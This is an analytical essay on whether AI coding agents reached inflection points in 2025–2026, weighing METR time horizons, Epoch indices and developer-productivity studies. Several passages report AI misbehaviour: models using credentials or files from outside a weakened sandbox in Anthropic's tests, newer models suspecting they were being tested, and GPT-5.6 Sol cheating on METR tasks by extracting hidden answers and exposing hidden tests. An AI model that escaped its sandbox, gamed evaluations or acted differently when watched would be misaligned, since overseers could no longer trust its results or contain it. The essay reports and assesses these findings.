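Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Fable 5.1 32.4%. Fable 5.2 would probably have seemed a large improvement to someone coming from Fable 5.1 but a small one to someone coming from Opus 5.5. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 was much wider on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, where they scored 41.3% and 21.3%. That makes the index the better test of whether Fable 5.2 has a new ability to build whatever a client describes.

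Failing up to half of these tasks does not refute Willison's criterion, which applies only to software that the user describes clearly. Cognition thinks models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and it deliberately wrote short requests to find out what happens when a user leaves things unsaid.

Other benchmarks come closer to his condition. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* used 65 changes that the company's engineers had already merged, and graded each attempt only with the tests that came with the change. With three tries at each, the older Opus 5 solved 62 at least once. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* covers MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild a whole program, with the original's output as an exact description. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 56% of the tasks, including a 16,000-line biology toolkit, but no model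 rebuilt any of the largest programs. Those results date from June and cover only models older than Fable 5, so they can't settle the question for Fable 5.2.

A model working for Willison has other advantages over one attempting the average FrontierCode task. Willison is the maintainer, so he knows the project's unwritten rules and can spell out any the model misses. He can also comment on the model's work and have it try again. If the first attempt satisfies him half the time and each round of comments fixes half of the remaining failures, the success rate after two rounds is 87.5%. He also chooses the tasks and can avoid any he expects to go badly.

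Even the model's taste in code depends partly on the prompt. Willison quoted Anthropic's advice to tell Fable 5.2 that it owns the code. In Anthropic's tests on small tasks, the model merged duplicated code in about 75% of runs with that instruction and in under 10% without it. An agent that acts as if the code belongs to someone else will often leave the duplication alone or add to it. This tendency may have lowered Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode, which rewards reusing existing code.

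### What other users made of it

Many of the most favorable comments came through Anthropic. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its title from a comment by Tom Pritchard of Shopify, who said he could usually settle an idea with the model in a few turns and then trust it to finish. The article also describes an Anthropic demonstration in which more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days.

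But Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 rather than Fable 5.2 as a "daily driver", and Mowshowitz, who has no product to sell, agreed. Willison uses both. He gave Opus 5.5 the charting add-on when Fable 5.2 was already available, and on 11 November he used Fable to catalogue his collection of small web tools because he had some of his weekly allowance left. If most people can't see a difference in most of their work, Fable 5.2 hasn't crossed a threshold for them, even if it has for Willison.

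Part of the improvement may also come from outside the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. When a request is blocked, an older model answers it instead, as happened halfway through the scrollbar session in June. Fewer interruptions would make Fable feel more dependable even if its answers were no better.

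The same article reports a change in the persistence that had alarmed Willison. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them tasks that mostly required breaking out of it. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's abilities, used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases. Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of Fable 5.2, did so in 3.1%. However, the new models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, so they may behave differently in real use.

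### How long Willison took to recognise the earlier changes

On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison could not say that it had made a meaningful difference to his work. He called it an inflection point 41 days later. He took about as long to say the same of Opus 5.5. Three days after its release, he was still telling an audience that designing enjoyable games was a job for people. He had changed his mind by mid-October, about three weeks after the release, and was writing of an inflection point by 3 November, about six weeks after it.

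Willison assessed Fable 5 much more quickly. He called it "something of a beast" after five and a half hours, and within two days he had described the behaviour that he later used to define the class.

The difference probably comes from what Willison had to see. He could see Fable building its own tools in a single session, but he could only judge reliability over many jobs. In 20 jobs, a model with an 80% success rate fails about four times and one with a 90% success rate fails about twice, a difference that could easily be luck. With the games, he first had to think of asking for more fun.

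The ability he suggests for Fable 5.2 would take even longer to confirm. He would have to see it build many kinds of software, including kinds he knows little about, and then find out whether he can still change that software a year later. Fifteen days is too short for that, and would also have been too short for him to see the importance of Opus 4.5, so he was right to leave the question open.

His record can't show how often he makes the opposite mistake. The essay covers three changes that still looked important months later, and leaves out any release that thrilled him for two weeks and then faded. His abandoned projects from the previous winter suggest that this happens. He had also postponed problems for years before Fable 5.2, many of them already thought through, and he can clear that backlog only once. The backlog had not run out by early December. Datasette gained two more substantial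 features on 30 November and 1 December, for editing many-to-many relationships between tables and importing very large files.

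## Whether tests show sudden jumps or steady progress

Willison dates each inflection point by when his own work changed. Tests can help show whether the models' abilities also jumped at those times or kept rising at their usual pace until he noticed. A longer version of the earlier arithmetic shows that a steady rise alone could explain his experience with coding agents.

### How steady progress can feel sudden

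Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job, and one wrong step spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability P = p^20. The job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Directing the agent and checking its result takes 25 minutes, and if the result is wrong, the programmer throws it away and does the job by hand. The expected time in minutes is therefore

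25 + (1 − P) × 60.

| Success per step | Success on the whole job | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 64 minutes |
| 98% | 67% | 45 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 36 minutes |

At 95% per step, using the agent takes four minutes longer than working alone, and at 98% it saves 15 minutes. The agent breaks even when P is 25/60, or 42%, which requires about 95.7% per step. An improvement of less than one percentage point from 95% is therefore enough for the agent to start saving time, although the model itself doesn't change abruptly at 95.7%.

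The same process can produce one threshold after another. A 100-step job with a 99% success rate per step succeeds 37% of the time, about as often as the 20-step job does at 95%. If developers keep reducing the error rate at a constant pace, small jobs become worth handing to a model first, and large ones some months later. Willison's move from everyday coding problems in November to much harder ones in June could have happened without any sudden change in the models.

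Real agents don't fit the assumptions of this example very well. Their mistakes come in clusters, because an agent that misunderstands a job gets many steps wrong. If an agent gets every step right in half its jobs and 90% of steps right in the other half, it still averages 95% per step, but it finishes 56% of the jobs instead of 36%. People also often repair a failed attempt rather than discard it. If a repair took 20 minutes, the agent would already save time at 95% accuracy per step.

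Having an agent test its own work makes a bigger difference. If it catches and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its success rate on the whole job rises from 36% to 82%, even though the model's first drafts are no better. This only works for mistakes that the tests detect, but it means a model can become much more useful by getting better at checking.

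### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known attempt to track this kind of progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free tokens.

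METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, and the model may take far less. METR collects software and research tasks, and times people doing them or estimates how long they would take. The tasks have to range from very short to very long to put weak and strong models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* describes the original mixture, which ran from 66 one-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours.

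METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h / 4^(1/k).

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. On a logarithmic chart, growth with a constant doubling time is a straight line. A sudden jump would put a model well above the line, and a lasting acceleration would make the line steeper.

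The 20-step example helps explain why the line could be straight. With a 5% chance of error at each step, an agent has an even chance of completing a job of 13 or 14 steps. If the error rate halves to 2.5%, it has an even chance of completing a job of 27 steps. A developer that halves the error rate every few months would therefore double the horizon every few months.

### November 2025 on METR's scale

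These are METR's estimates for models released around Willison's first date and in the months after. The ranges are 95% intervals, and METR did not measure every model with both sets of tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.0–4.2) | |
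| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours (1.4–6.9) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

When Opus 4.5 came out, 109 days after GPT-5, it had the longest time horizon METR had measured, but it was not ahead of the trend. At one doubling every 131 days, GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours would have grown to a little over six hours by then, and Opus 4.5 reached 5.3. The estimate for Opus 4.6, from Understanding AI, implies a bigger rise over a shorter time, but Willison doesn't claim an inflection point for February.

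He had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, though, and the gap between those two looks larger. On the old tasks, the horizon went from 2.0 to 4.8 hours in eight weeks. But when METR ran the same tasks with new testing software, it got 2.7 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.5 hours for Opus 4.5. Changing only the software reduced the ratio between them from 2.4 to 1.6.

Willison claims that the agents became reliable, so the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR therefore found no clear improvement in November on jobs that take a person half an hour. If steps were independent and equally hard, as in the 20-step example, a 50% horizon of 4.8 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about an hour and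 a half. Opus 4.5 failed at more short tasks than those assumptions predict.

A few odd failures may have caused this. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved every task shorter than a minute, and wondered how much higher Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been if Opus had done the same. The commenter also noted that Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. METR's curve can only fall as tasks get longer. Given Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, the curve predicts about 57% success on a three-hour task, more than twice the model's actual success rate on tasks of about that length.

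The intervals are also too wide to date a change to a particular month. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, argues that METR's results show a trend over several years but can't distinguish models released close together. Even the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart, overlap substantially. METR also runs models in its own harness, so its results wouldn't show an improvement that came from combining Opus 4.5 with Claude Code.

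METR's figures therefore support the gradual part of Willison's first point. They don't show that reliability jumped, but his definition of an inflection point doesn't require a jump.

### Why the measure ran out in 2026

METR can measure a model well only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. By February, Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. Understanding AI explained that this made it difficult to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact.

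Long tasks are scarce because creating them and timing people on them is expensive. METR's set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A few lucky or unlucky attempts at those five longest tasks can change the result a lot. In March, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle through the end of the year to build tasks that could measure the true horizon, and guessed that it would exceed 100 hours by then.

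Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another case it submitted work containing code to reveal the hidden tests. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). The estimate rises to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if those attempts are left out and to more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, so they don't establish whether Sol belonged in the same class as Fable 5. Willison's dates of June and July partly depend on that.

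Time horizons grew very regularly until they reached the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, counts eight doublings between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a horizon of 17 hours in April 2026, or one about every 140 days. Even Mythos Preview doesn't clearly depart from the trend. At the faster pace METR measured since 2024, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would have grown to about 15 by the time Mythos Preview came out, and METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Because that estimate is only a lower limit, Mythos Preview could still have been far above the trend.

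Nathan Witkin would give METR's chart little weight even where it has enough tasks. He argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people, drawn from a narrow circle, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work in that a computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. Willison's best examples from June share some of these features, since a program can check whether a scrollbar has disappeared. His work on Datasette is less like METR's tasks, because a bad decision there can affect users for years.

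METR continued testing public models with other methods. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### The step at Mythos

A measure that combines many benchmarks is less likely to run out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single ability score C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a that describes how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The model's expected score on that benchmark is

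1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Epoch AI can then add a harder benchmark to the same scale, as long as some of the models tested on it were also tested on older ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several possible shapes for progress since 2023 by checking how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it. It used four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, and three of them showed an acceleration. The best fit for those three was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the break had features of both explanations, a jump and a lasting acceleration. It came more than a year before Willison's first inflection point,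 since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index for its models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the measured acceleration depends on the date chosen for a bend in the trend line. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the bend is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) if it is at Opus 4.6. The second increase is larger because Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6 after two months, a gain that would have taken about six months at the old rate.

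The public models that followed scored only slightly higher. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic put Fable 5 at 161, roughly the same as Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 at 162.1. On this index, the improvement Willison noticed in June had happened by April, when only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. Opus 5 also scores slightly higher than Fable 5, although Willison leaves it out of the Fable class. The index measures general strength and doesn't isolate persistence, which is how he defines the class.

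The clearest evidence of a jump comes from computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, for instance by writing an input that makes a browser run an attacker's code. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

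Some people had doubted, based on comparisons of the two models, that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that several of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

The gain was less clear in finding flaws, which is a different skill. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they looked harder. Other AI tools had already examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's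 practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

Part of that advantage came from its skill at exploiting flaws. Turning a suspected flaw into a working attack confirms that the flaw is real, and a persistent agent needs this kind of check.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar pattern in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at self-contained hacking puzzles, and improved significantly at simulated attacks with many stages. It completed the whole attack on one simulated network, called Cooling Tower, in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Because the attack is a long chain of steps, Mythos Preview could have become the first to complete it without a sudden improvement in every underlying skill.

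Hacking a network has a definite goal, a large choice of tools and a clear sign of success, so these tests are the best support for Willison's second inflection point. But the change appears in them two months before he could see it, and they don't cover the ordinary debugging that impressed him.

### Whether progress has sped up since October 2025

METR's study of Anthropic addresses a different possibility, that progress sped up and stayed faster. METR's researchers examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D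 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the figure from Anthropic's index alone as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A doubled pace would not have produced a sudden change by 24 November 2025. If growth rose from 15.5 to about 29 points a year in October, the models would have gained only about one extra point a month. After two months they would have been two points ahead of the old trend, a quarter of the later gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. By the autumn of 2026, their lead over the old trend would have exceeded that gap.

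The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Willison can only use what companies release, so he would see occasional large jumps even if Anthropic's internal progress were smooth.

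The philosopher Toby Ord disputes how to read the scores. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. If that gain is treated separately, the remaining progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the scores. Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the public report as commercially sensitive and risky to share, so outsiders can't fully judge between Ord and METR.

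*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) considers other explanations for Mythos being ahead of trend, including luck and Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR also thinks catching up is possible, because the acceleration looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. Todd's revenue figures show how a change in who leads can look like a general acceleration. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

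METR thinks AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting Anthropic's researchers. It gave little weight to an informal poll in which staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive. The acceleration seems to have started in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. This timing is only weak evidence that the reliable agents of Willison's first point caused the faster progress behind his second, because METR says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

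The estimate covers tasks that are easy to grade. Infobae reports that METR warns the estimate may therefore exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A faster pace on well-specified tasks fits Willison's second point fairly well, because that point concerns problems where a person can state the goal. The result is much less informative about qualities that are hard to grade, such as whether a game is fun.

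### Opus 5.5 and the missing measure of fun

Tests of Opus 5.5 are the obvious place to look for the third change. METR (2026) evaluated the model before its September release, with ten working days of access. It wanted to know whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5, and whether the model would do so from then on.

METR used five tasks, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated Opus 5.5 as equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research, but far from able to replace the company's researchers. It also said that Anthropic's measures did not show a sustained doubling in pace attributable to AI, and that external testing led to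 the same conclusion.

This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, six weeks later, that the pace had roughly doubled. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR had also seen results from newer models by then. But it did say that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

These tests were meant to judge risk, so a model could do well on all of them and still design a dull game. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) comes closer to Willison's third point, but only in one sentence. An unnamed tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt, and Opus 5.5 scored highest for graphics and polish. Willison's raccoon games already looked impressive in August, but they lacked a reason to keep playing.

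According to the same announcement, Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. That gives no sign of a general jump in late September, though a model could improve at game design without improving much elsewhere. A useful test would be to give several models the same idea, budget and instructions, then have strangers play the games without knowing which model made each one. Without such a test, the claim about games in October depends on Willison's judgement and a few similar reports.

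### Changes in how people build software

O'Shei identifies inflection points by changes in system design or running costs, not by benchmarks. He warns that teams who treat every new model as a structural change will keep rewriting their software. He thinks real inflection points are rare because the tools, tests and rules around a model have to mature before anyone can rely on it. By this standard, an inflection point could come months after the model that made it possible, and on a different date for each company.

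Fable 5 gives a mixed result on this test. A more reliable model lets a team remove defensive code, but one as persistent as Fable 5 also needs a stronger sandbox and better records of what it does. Careful teams may therefore have changed their system designs for Fable 5 mainly by adding defences. O'Shei also mentions agents whose long jobs become auditable services, a higher standard than a successful session on Willison's own computer.

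Thorsten Ball has his own list of three changes in 2026, all of them working practices at Amp, the coding-agent company where he works. Ball and his colleagues moved all their development onto remote machines. They began asking agents for "irrefutable proof" that their work was correct. They also let agents do everything from writing the code to releasing it and watching for problems, except write to the database.

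Ball thinks asking for proof made the biggest difference. This fits Willison's second point, because an agent can only provide proof if it can work out how to test the result itself. Giving agents control of releases depends on reliability, so it has more to do with the first point. Moving to remote machines needed no new model, though it presumably made it easier to run many agents at once. Nothing on Ball's list resembles Willison's third point. Amp sells a coding agent, so Ball has an interest in these practices catching on. He gives no figures for how many faults they prevented or how many hours they saved.

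In the comments under his post, one reader asked what would count as proof that code has the right structure, which passing tests don't show. Another pointed out a gap in the rule about the database. Agents at Amp can switch features on for real users, and a newly activated feature may write to the database through code that has never handled real traffic.

Ball doesn't tie his three changes to any model's release. He says programmers now live on "a different timeline" from one another. One person he describes can spend only $50 a week on a cheaper model and doesn't believe agents change anything. Another finishes two weeks' work in a day, then has to wait for a manager to decide what comes next.

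## How far software development changed beyond one programmer

Willison ends his essay by claiming that software development has "transformed beyond recognition" within a year. This claim extends far beyond his own November releases, and studies of other programmers can partly test it. They find that people with coding agents produce much more code, but the number of finished products grows far less. The two largest studies end by May 2026, before Fable 5 came out, so they are mainly evidence about his first inflection point.

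### A company that asked for twice as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a twelve-month target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses and pays for commercial coding tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

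In early 2025 an active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed when the email went out, and it took ten months to approach the target.

The researchers found little sign that people were splitting one change into two to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

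Spending on Claude Code rose with output, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request.

Code quality did not visibly collapse, and reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Programmers usually revert, or undo, a change because it has broken something. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people at the company were looking at less of the code. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A low revert rate is also weak evidence about whether the code will be hard to change in two years.

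### How much of the increase AI caused

The company did not hand out AI tools at random. Its early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over those months, a method called difference-in-differences:

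effect = (adopter's output after − before) − (colleagues' output after − before)

If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while comparable colleagues go from 20 to 24, the method attributes six of the ten extra pull requests to AI.

This removes lasting differences between people and anything that affected everybody in the same month, such as pressure from the target. It can't remove other changes that start at the same time as the AI use. For example, a developer might install Claude Code in the same week they decide to clear a backlog, and the method would attribute all the extra work to AI.

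The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, not 2.09. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. They are less sure of the later gain, because productive developers also accumulate AI use faster. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, put the average effect at roughly 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate the effect, because they assume the company-wide surge of early 2026 would have happened anyway. The study is good evidence that AI raised output at this company, but much weaker evidence of how much.

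The study can't confirm a threshold in November 2025 either. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose to about 90%, and rose fastest after Opus 4.5 came out, which fits Willison's account. But the researchers also tested a fake release date in August 2025, when none of the three Claude models in the study was released, and it had as large an apparent effect on output as the real dates. The logs don't record which model each developer used, and developers adopted each new model over several months.

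Within the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He and his colleagues consider the company unusually favourable for AI and regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of the process. They used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's internal data on AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers, to estimate the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

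| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure excludes any contribution from agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate that contribution because those agents can't publish a release themselves.

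By 2025 it was hard to find programmers who were certainly not using AI, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check whether adopting any new tool produced a similar jump. But people may start using an agent just as they begin a big project, and matching on past activity would not reveal that.

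The authors explain the shrinking gain with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Zero means not at all. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at that next stage grows by a factor of

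(θA^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is between 0 and 1 and describes how much that stage depends on the one before. Take θ = 0.5 as an illustration. Twice as much code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. Even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it by more than about 26%, because someone still has to do the rest of the work.

People shift their effort when code becomes quicker to write, so the model is a simplification. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a programmer who used to publish a release with two new features may now publish one with five.

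### Review, testing, decisions and demand

Review is the best-documented obstacle. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author. The company kept up mostly by relying more on automated reviewers and auto-approval.

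AI can help the reviewers too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide a review. But the study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the extra volume. Its interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI because they already have too much to review.

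Checking and repairing the code also takes time. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 76% of regular AI users said they were coding faster, but 58% of developers said they now spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it. These answers are people's impressions, and they don't measure how much time developers saved overall.

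Somebody also has to decide what to build. Birchtree's *Software authorship* quotes the developer Lex Friedman, whose first prompt for a game was about 1,000 words long and covered only a small part of it. Friedman has since written tens of thousands more words of prompts. *Software authorship* agrees that agentic coding was in "a whole other era" a year earlier, but puts the tools' ability to make software without significant human involvement at still "close to zero". That is too strong for small programs, since Willison's Tree Appreciator needed only one prompt. It's closer to the truth for a product with many parts, where writing the description takes a lot of work.

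Demirer and colleagues also examined Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply at Apple and Chrome, less at Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But people's total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the apps are worse or people need longer to discover them.

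However, downloads are a poor measure of some of the software that agents have made worth writing. Willison's program for locating a beep worked for its one user without being listed in any app store. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own staff, which could have improved a great deal without affecting these figures.

### METR's trials with and without AI

METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, which helps separate the effect of the tool from the habits of the people who choose it. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, according to Fortune, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%).

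The participants had known these large projects for an average of five years, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. An agent working on jsdom had to understand a lot of unfamiliar code, while the person directing it already knew the code well. The small gain in old projects at He and colleagues' company fits this result. But the trial ended before any of Willison's inflection points, so it did not test the models he was using by November.

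METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR itself considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants admitted holding back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

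Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. The true saving is 27.5%, but the trial measures 5% if the developer submits only the first 70. The real bias was probably smaller, since most developers didn't report withholding tasks, but METR thinks its estimates are likely too low.

A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while one was working, had trouble saying how long any single task had taken. METR concluded that developers were likely getting a bigger speed-up by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

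People clearly value the tools if they turn down paid work, on tasks they would choose themselves, because they would have to do half of it by hand. They could still be wrong about how much time they save, as the first group was.

### How unevenly programmers use agents

Agent use grew quickly during the year. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 37% of the people it surveyed in April used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026) reports much higher use in a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, of whom 68% used agents daily and 90% at least once a week. Use of Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% in that survey.

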